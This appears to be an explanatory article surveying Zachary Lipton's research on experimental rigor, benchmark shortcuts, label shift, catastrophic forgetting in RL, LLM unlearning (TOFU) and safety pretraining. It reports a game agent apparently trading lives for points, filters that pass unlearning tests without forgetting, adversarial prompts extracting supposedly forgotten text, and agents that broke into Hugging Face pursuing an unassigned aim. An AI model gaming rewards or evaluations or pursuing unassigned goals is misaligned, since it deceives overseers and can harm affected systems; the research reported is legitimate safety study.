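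Lipton and Steinhardt advised authors to examine their system's errors, run ablations, and check whether a result survives a change of settings or dataset. They said reviewers should ask themselves whether they would have accepted the paper if its authors had done a worse job. For example, one paper might describe a simple idea that works and two that failed, while another combines three ideas, without ablations, and gets the same improvement. Lipton and Steinhardt thought the first paper should score higher, although it looks less impressive. They also wanted more surveys that remove exaggerated claims from earlier work, and more room for critical papers at conferences, though they admitted a conflict of interest on this last point.

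Some readers of drafts objected that a fast, careless field might learn more than a slow, careful one. They compared research to the standard method of training a neural network, which takes many rough steps and usually reaches a good result sooner than a method that calculates each step exactly. The 2012 paper that began the boom in deep learning combined several techniques without ablations, and some later proved unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt conceded that its results were so important, and its experiments required so much computation, that waiting for ablations might not have been worthwhile. They also acknowledged that strict standards might keep out unusual ideas and delay publication, as in economics, where a single paper can take years to publish.

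They replied that meeting their standards usually takes only a few days of experiments and more careful writing, and that researchers should ignore the standards if a good idea could not otherwise appear. They added that several of the papers behind deep learning's success were careful experimental studies. The estimate of a few days does not fit large language models, where removing one component may mean repeating an expensive training run. But that difficulty affects only ablations, and researchers with the largest models can still say when they are guessing, leave out irrelevant theorems and choose modest names.

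### Hiding the question or the passage

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested whether models needed to read to do well on reading comprehension benchmarks, which give a model a passage and a question about it. They hid the question by replacing it with one chosen at random, and hid the passage by replacing it with meaningless text that still contained the possible answers. They then trained existing models on the altered data.

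They used five datasets. In the Children's Book Test, the model reads 20 sentences from a story and must choose which of ten words is missing from the next sentence. CNN and Who-did-What remove a name from a sentence about a news story. In SQuAD, the model must select its answer from a paragraph. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD's, which measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

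| Benchmark | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

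(The verb and preposition scores come from a weaker type of model than the scores for names and nouns.)

The fifth dataset, bAbI, has 20 tasks built from computer-generated stories with a vocabulary of 150 words. Models given only the passage scored over 50% on 14 of the tasks. On one task, a model given only the question scored 91%, compared with 93% for a model given both.

The model did slightly better at verbs and prepositions without the passage, presumably because the rest of the sentence often shows which word is missing. The passage did help with names, raising the score from 50.6% to 74.9%, but the model got about two thirds of that higher score without it. A reader who knew only the 74.9% would have greatly overestimated how much reading the model did. SQuAD and CNN did much better on this check. CNN replaces names with anonymous labels, so a model cannot rely on what it has learned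 about a famous person.

Kaushik and Lipton also reported that models could do about as well on the Children's Book Test when given only the last of the 20 sentences. This evidence is weaker because accuracy on common nouns fell from 31.6% to 24.8%, and on names the model scored under 23% whether it had one sentence or all 20. A model scoring 74.9% might benefit from the other 19 sentences even though this one did not.

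They recommended that anyone who publishes a benchmark also report scores with the question or passage missing. They suspected that researchers had an incentive to leave out unflattering results, because a conference may be more likely to accept a new dataset without them.

### Editing reviews to remove misleading clues

A model can also read the whole text and rely on the wrong words. Models trained to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable often treat "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. These are spurious correlations, patterns that predict the answer in the training data but have no bearing on it. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried to remove them by paying people to rewrite reviews.

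The editors had to reverse a review's verdict while keeping the review coherent and changing nothing else. One unfavourable review mentioned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film 3 stars out of 10. The editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and 3 stars to 8. An editor who reverses a review of a horror film this way keeps the word "horror". The word then appears in one favourable and one unfavourable review, so it no longer predicts the verdict.

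Kaushik and colleagues collected revised versions of 2,440 reviews and used about 1,700 pairs for training. The table gives the accuracy of two of their five models, an LSTM and Google's BERT, on original and revised reviews kept for testing.

| Training data | LSTM, original reviews | LSTM, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
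| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

Adding revised reviews also doubles the amount of training data, and the last row controls for this. Adding 1,700 original reviews raised the LSTM's score on revised reviews by only 3.9 points, while adding 1,700 revised ones raised it by 36.3. BERT had less to gain, perhaps because it had already learned from far more text.

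The test on revised reviews favours the method, since the models had trained on other reviews edited under the same instructions. Text from other sources is a fairer test. With equal amounts of training data, the models whose training data included revised reviews did better in 14 of 15 comparisons on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews, for example, rose from 80.0% to 85.1%.

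The method has done less well on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared a model trained on 8,300 original and edited examples with one trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. The edited data gave no advantage on text from other sources. The model trained on it did worse when the researchers added the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to test examples, perhaps because editors had often used negation to create contradictions. The researchers concluded that there is no obvious reason to pay for edits if an edit takes as long as writing a new example.

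Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offered an explanation. If an editor reverses the answer for a caption about two children eating by changing "eating" to "drinking", the model learns to look at verbs. It may then miss the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three", because the edits have made numbers look irrelevant. In a simplified linear model, with genuine and spurious clues equally strong, they proved that editing does more harm than good whenever the edits cover less than about 77% of the genuine signal. Their experiments showed the same problem when a model was trained on edits that inserted words. It scored 79.3% on other insertions, against 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary data, but only 67.8% against 75.2% on edits that replaced words.

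Lipton's group had meanwhile studied why the method succeeded with reviews. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) predicted that a model would handle new kinds of text worse if they scrambled the words editors had changed, and better if they scrambled the words editors had left alone. On Yelp reviews, a simple model's accuracy fell by about 28.7 points when they scrambled the changed words and rose by 1.5 when they scrambled the others. For the inference task, they scrambled words that annotators had highlighted as the reason for the answer, and BERT's accuracy on new text fell by 21.3 to 31.5 points, compared with 2.3 to 5.5 points when they scrambled the other words. They called their analysis speculative, as *Troubling Trends* had asked authors to do.

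Researchers now often have language models write the edits, and the results are still mixed. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that such edits made models less robust on English inference but generally more robust on another dataset. In *Macro* (2026), only one of the tested methods for generating edits consistently improved accuracy, and another reduced it. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a larger gain, from 62.8% to 74.6%, but on edited test examples, which favor this kind of training. The gain on ordinary examples was 1.2 points. The original finding about reviews therefore looks sound, but it does not extend to language tasks in general.

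### When the population changes

Lipton and Steinhardt noted that "generalization" can mean doing well on new examples from the same source or doing well in a different population. A good test score is evidence only of the first. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) studied a kind of change that researchers can correct for. Their example was a model that detects pneumonia in X-rays. It learns from data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, but in January it suddenly flags 5% of patients. The hospital wants to know how many patients are ill without waiting for doctors to diagnose them all.

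Let s be the share of ill patients that the model flags, f the share of healthy patients that it wrongly flags, and π the share of patients who are ill. Then

share flagged = s·π + f·(1 − π), so π = (share flagged − f) / (s − f).

If a test catches 80% of cases, wrongly flags 10% of non-cases, and flags 31% of a new population, the prevalence is (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 30%. The flagged share is close to the prevalence here because missed cases and false alarms almost cancel out. If the test flagged 17% of people, the prevalence would be only 10%.

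The calculation assumes label shift, meaning that the proportion of ill people changes but ill people look the same to the test as before, and so do healthy people. This is often reasonable in medicine, because a disease causes its symptoms in much the same way however many people have it. The assumption fails if a new strain produces fainter signs on an X-ray or the hospital buys a different scanner. Say 30% of people are ill but the test now catches only 60% of them. It will flag 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 25% of people, and the formula will give a prevalence of about 21% instead of 30%. The hospital can't detect this mistake from the 25% alone, so somebody has to diagnose a sample of the new patients to check the assumption.

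The method also needs training data with examples of both ill and healthy people, and a test that flags the two groups at different rates, since otherwise s − f is zero. The test does not have to be accurate. Lipton and colleagues proved how the error shrinks with more data and extended the method to any number of categories. They acknowledged that epidemiologists had published a forerunner in 1966, which they learned about after submitting the paper.

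### What benchmarks and papers can hide in 2026

Lipton also co-wrote the paper on Stochastic Activation Pruning, a defence that randomly switches off parts of a neural network to protect it against inputs altered to fool it. The defence failed when Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (2018) tested it with stronger attacks.

Kaushik and Lipton had found models that scored well without the ability a benchmark was meant to measure. Current models often have the ability but use it inconsistently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and given several tries they solved every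 group at least once. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose errors are random, will answer four questions in a row correctly only 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of the time. A company that wants to automate a task needs to know how often a model is right every time, which the usual single score does not measure. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where giving models more time to reason helped much less than it did with text. But they had built the benchmark from questions that at least one of five recent models got wrong in four tries, and preferred failures that would seem absurd. The results show that strong models still make elementary mistakes, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

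AI has also worsened the shortage of reviewers that Lipton and Steinhardt described. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. These figures appear in *Explaining the New Policies*, a 2026 document from the programme committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading theoretical computer science conference. The committee wrote that AI tools had made it much easier for people to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. It feared that such authors would not be able to answer basic questions at the conference.

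For 2027, STOC limits each author to five submissions, publishes every submission with its authors' names and lets authors and reviewers use AI if they disclose it. An author must also explain the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. This could punish a nervous speaker who understands the work, and a fluent speaker could rehearse an explanation that AI helped to prepare. Despite these rules, submissions rose from about 800 in each of the two previous years to 1,665 on the public list for 2027.

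Other conferences ask less of authors. FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) replaced the ban with a rule that authors must disclose substantial use of AI and take full responsibility for the paper. Reviewers then know that AI wrote an explanation, but not whether the explanation is true. At STOC, a computer can sometimes check a proof even when its author does not understand it. A computer cannot similarly check why a model's score improved, so authors who do not understand their own papers are a greater problem for machine learning conferences.

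## Research on catastrophic errors, unlearning and safer language models

Lipton has also researched how to prevent harm. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found that a program that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid a disaster, forget about it and then cause it again. They imagined a self-driving car that had to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember to avoid them.

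### Why a learning agent repeats its disasters

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and receives numerical rewards. Lipton and his co-authors studied the deep Q-network, in which a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Engineers often train the network on a store of the agent's recent experiences. Once the agent has learned not to crash, crash-free experiences gradually replace those with crashes. The network is then no longer trained on the situations that lead to a crash, and its estimates for them can drift until the agent favors them again. A bigger penalty for crashing doesn't help, because it disappears from the store along with the crash. Keeping every experience only delays the problem, since crashes become a tiny share of the total.

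They demonstrated this with a game they called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a hill, takes a small step left or right each turn, and earns more the higher it stands, but dies if it steps off the edge. The simple rule of going left above a certain height and right below it solves the game. The standard agent quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with further training it began going right every time and fell off.

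Their solution was to train a second network, the "fear model", to estimate the probability that a situation will soon lead to disaster. After each disaster, the program adds the last few situations before it to a list of dangerous ones, which it keeps for good, and the earlier situations to a list of safe ones. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both lists, so it never stops seeing dangerous examples. When the main network learns from an experience, it adjusts its estimate towards the target

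y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the second term is the estimated value of the best next action. F(s′) is the fear model's probability of disaster, and λ sets how heavily it counts. In Adventure Seeker, λ was 40. Suppose a step up the hill earns 0.9 now and an estimated 30 later, but the fear model gives a 50% chance of disaster. The target falls from 30.9 to 30.9 − 40 × 0.5 = 10.9, so a safer step down the hill can look better.

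With the fear model, every agent stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the fear model had to recognise danger about 20 moves ahead, because five moves before a fall it was already too late to recover. The researchers also tested the fear model on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a disaster. In Asteroids the agent scored more and died less. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the standard agent scored nothing in several thousand games, while the agent with the fear model improved rapidly. In Seaquest the agent with the fear model scored more but died about as often as the standard agent, perhaps because it had found a way to trade lives for points.

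They also proved that the penalty lowers the agent's average reward only slightly if the best strategy rarely enters danger. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best strategy enters dangerous situations with probability at most ε, the loss is at most λε. With ε = 1% and λ = 0.5, the value they used for the Atari games, the loss is at most 0.005. With λ = 40, the limit rises to 0.4, so the guarantee is weak in Adventure Seeker unless the best strategy almost never goes near the edge.

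The method needs someone to specify what counts as a disaster, and the agent has to cause a few disasters before the fear model can predict them. That is acceptable in a game, and perhaps for a robot that bumps into furniture, but the method can't protect against a catastrophe that can happen only once.

### Inventing people for a model to forget

Forgetting was a fault in these agents, but people sometimes want a language model to forget. A private person mentioned on one web page may have a legal right to make a company delete her data, and retraining a large model without that page would be very expensive. Researchers have developed unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. It is hard to check whether this has worked, because researchers usually don't know how the model would have behaved without the data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and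 colleagues, 2024), which Lipton co-wrote, addresses this problem by using data about invented people.

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. In a first attempt, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "shadows" and "tides", so the researchers specified details such as birthplaces, parents' jobs and title words themselves. They then fine-tuned, or further trained, two existing models on all 4,000 question-answer pairs. An unlearning method has to remove what a model learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, called the forget set, and preserve what it learned about the others, the retain set. The researchers also fine-tuned another copy of each model on the retain set alone, to show how a model behaves without any training on the forget set.

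To compare the two, they used the truth ratio, which measures how much a model prefers a correct answer c to five wrong answers w₁, …, w₅ to the same question q:

R = [⅕ · Σ P(wᵢ | q)^(1/|wᵢ|)] / P(c | q)^(1/|c|).

The exponents adjust for the length of each answer. One fictitious author, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction, and a wrong answer is that she writes romance. If the wrong answers have an average adjusted probability of 0.1 and the correct one has 0.4, the ratio is 0.25. A ratio near 1 means the model gives the correct answer about the same adjusted probability as the wrong answers have on average. The correct answer is reworded from the fine-tuning version because training makes the original wording unusually probable.

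A model can guess correctly about someone it was never trained on, so one ratio proves little. The researchers calculate the ratio for every question about the forgotten authors, for both the unlearned model and the comparison copy, and apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The resulting p-value, called forget quality, is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value below 0.05 is good evidence that the models differ, but a high value is weaker evidence that they are alike, because the test can miss a difference, especially with only two forgotten authors and 40 questions.

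An unlearned model must also remain useful. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, from three measures each applied to the retained authors, real authors and general facts. One bad score pulls a harmonic mean down sharply. If eight scores are 0.9 and one is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the harmonic mean is 0.31.

Maini and colleagues tried four unlearning methods, none of which worked. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the model worse at predicting the answers it should forget. Two variants also train the model to keep its performance, or its original predictions, on the retain set. The fourth method trains the model to reply that it does not know. When Meta's Llama-2-7B had to forget two authors, its utility held up but its forget quality never rose above 0.01. With more authors to forget, some versions achieved high forget quality but became unusable,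 including one that answered a question about an author's plans with a sentence ending "running running running".

### Passing the test without forgetting

Later methods did much better. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 for two authors, and *EvoMU* (2026) reports nearly complete forgetting of ten authors with little loss of other knowledge. But a high score on TOFU may be weak evidence of forgetting. For *Position* (2024), Thaker, Hu and colleagues wrote a filter that refuses to respond if the question or answer contains the full name of an author the model was supposed to forget. It correctly blocked every question when there were 2 or 10 such authors and 99.7% when there were 20, although the underlying model had forgotten nothing. TOFU's forget quality does not reward a fixed refusal, however, because the comparison copy makes up an answer.

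Thaker and colleagues also asked models about two authors at once, one forgotten and one retained. A model trained to respond that it did not know refused to answer about either. Another system, which first classifies each question as forbidden or allowed, answered both correctly. They found a similar weakness in a model that had unlearned hazardous biology. When they replaced one wrong option in harmless multiple-choice questions with "SARS-CoV-2", the model's accuracy across general subjects fell by 28%. The original model generally did better after the same change.

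Lipton's group had already devised a stricter check. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, count a text as memorised if a prompt shorter than the text makes the model reproduce it exactly. Their compression ratio is

|y| / |x*|,

where |y| is the length of the text and |x*| the length of the shortest prompt that produces it, both in tokens (words or parts of words). If a 6-token prompt produces a 24-token quotation, the ratio is 4. The prompt can be gibberish. A program searches for it, starting with five random tokens, removing one after each success and adding five after each failure. Because the prompt must be shorter than the text, nobody can pass off an instruction to repeat a sentence as proof of memorisation.

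The researchers never found a short prompt that produced random strings, or news sentences published after the model's training. They found one for almost half of the famous quotations when they used a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They then applied the test to TOFU. After 16 steps of gradient ascent, the model could not complete any of the answers it had been trained to forget word for word, but short prompts still produced many of them. The researchers also examined a version of Llama 2 that others had trained to forget Harry Potter. It could still answer questions about him in Russian, and hostile prompts in English drew out 50% of the correct answers, compared with 57% before unlearning.

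This test can show that a text is still in a model but cannot prove that it is gone, because the search may miss a short prompt. The test also covers only exact wording, and a model can store a person's birthplace without being able to reproduce any particular sentence about it.

In *OpenUnlearning*, another paper Lipton co-wrote, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared 12 of the many competing measures of unlearning. They trained 30 models on the information about the forgotten authors and 30 without it, then checked how well each measure could separate the two groups. The truth ratio did best, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a model that has forgotten something should also take as long to relearn it as a model that never knew it. The truth ratio did much worse on this condition and came third overall. The best measure overall was extraction strength,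 which depends on how much of an answer the model must see before it can complete the rest.

They also compared eight unlearning methods. The best, SimNPO, scored 0.53 overall, close to the 0.58 of a model never trained on the forget set, but other ways of combining the scores produced very different rankings. Gradient difference, one of the original TOFU methods, scored 0.97 for forgetting but only 0.003 for privacy. It made the model forget so aggressively that its behaviour differed from that of a model never trained on the data, which could reveal whose data a company had deleted.

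Research in 2026 has found more ways to recover forgotten information. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that further training on the forget set quickly restores what older methods removed. According to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), TOFU also does not test whether a model can work out a forgotten fact from related facts it has kept. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined models working as agents, reading their written reasoning and exchanges with other programs as well as their final answers. None of the 20 published methods they tested demonstrably removed a secret from a model's weights.

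When Yu and colleagues put the secret in the prompt or a database instead, tests like TOFU detected no leak, but the agents revealed it in 22% to 86% of queries. This is hardly a failure of unlearning, since changing a model cannot delete a record from a database, and the company can delete the record itself. But a customer who wants her birthday erased wants it removed everywhere the company stored it, and a good TOFU score doesn't show whether it is still in the database.

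### Changing what a model learns first

Because unlearning is difficult, Lipton and several colleagues tried to make models safer from the start. Developers usually pretrain a model on web text and teach it to refuse harmful requests afterwards. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the pretraining text itself for models with 1.7 billion parameters.

They began by scoring text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. GPT-4 labelled 10,000 examples, which they used to train a classifier for filtering 600 billion tokens. One model they tried mistakenly gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, apparently because it opened with a joke about the sun destroying the earth. They settled on two other classifiers and used the higher of the two scores, because they would rather flag harmless text than miss harmful text.

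The researchers used a language model to rewrite the mildly harmful text they had flagged, adding context instead of simply deleting it. This produced about 100 billion tokens. For example, the model turned a web page offering a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. They used the most harmful text to generate dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and then turned these dialogues into articles about ethics.

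The last stage inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful passages, with the tags making up 5% of each passage's length. The model learns to predict the tag wherever text becomes harmful. When it writes, a search procedure compares several continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the tag and chooses the most probable of the rest. Anyone running their own copy of the model can leave this procedure out.

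Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. It was 44% after ordinary pretraining and 11% after safety pretraining. The usual refusal training then brought the rate close to zero for both kinds of model, but the difference reappeared when the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety. The table shows the rate after this fine-tuning as they added each stage.

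| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harmfulness score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |
| Plus warning tags | 8.4% |

This is the kind of ablation Lipton and Steinhardt had asked for, and it shows that filtering alone did not help. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%, so introducing them earlier in training mattered.

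The average score on nine ordinary benchmarks hardly changed, going from 42.8% to 42.9% before the tags were added. But this is not very reassuring, because the model was so small that it had little general knowledge to lose. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, it scored 27.4% before and 28.8% after, when guessing would give 25%. Its score on the mathematics benchmark fell from 7.0% to 4.7%. The paper is also inconsistent about whether safety pretraining makes a model refuse more harmless requests: the introduction mentions a modest increase, while the results section reports none.

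### Whether harmful text should stay in

Other researchers have had more success with filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from training data, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents, and filtering became more effective as models grew. For their largest models, filtering made training about 7,000 times less efficient at producing medical ability. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes models with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained on filtered text, that resisted 10,000 steps of further training on material about biological threats.

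These results are compatible with those of Maini and colleagues because they concern different kinds of harm. Filtering can keep a model from learning virology, and a model that has not learned it cannot explain how to make a virus, even if it does not refuse the request. But writing a racist insult or a fraudulent email takes no special knowledge, so a model has to recognise that the request is harmful to avoid doing so. Maini and colleagues suggest that their model trained only on the safest text had never learned to do this. They call this explanation likely in one place and state it as fact in another, a habit Lipton had criticised in *Troubling Trends*.

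Independent research gives some support to their explanation. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that adding toxic text to pretraining made models produce more toxic text at first. But when researchers then trained or steered the models away from toxicity, those with 10% toxic text in their pretraining ended up less toxic than models pretrained on clean text. Adding toxic text therefore helps only developers who also carry out the second step. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also supports starting early. Models generally stayed safer after fine-tuning on mathematics if researchers had introduced the safety text at the beginning of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

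A developer could reasonably combine the approaches by removing detailed instructions for weapons and keeping ordinary nastiness in a form the model can learn to recognise. Even then, someone who has the missing data can train the model on it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a biological model whose developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers then improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes.

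### Mistakes nobody asked for

An attack success rate measures how a model responds to people who want to misuse it, but the people using Abridge's model want it to be right. One danger is that a drafted note will contain something nobody said. Abridge's software links passages of the note to the parts of the conversation they came from, so the doctor can check them before signing. This makes an invented symptom easier to catch than an omitted one, because an omitted symptom has no passage in the note to check. A trial that measured only how much time doctors saved would detect neither mistake, so somebody also has to compare the notes with the recordings.

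The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are a harder case because they apparently pursued an aim nobody had given them. Lipton's experiments do not test for this. His game-playing agents pursued a score the researchers chose, the TOFU models answered questions about invented authors, and the safety-pretrained models responded to one harmful request at a time. A model could do well on all these tests and still pursue an unintended goal when it works alone for hours. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is closer to the problem because it examines whether what a model reads about AI during pretraining affects how well its behaviour matches what people want. Adding artificial texts for this purpose improved the model's behaviour and only marginally affected its general abilities.
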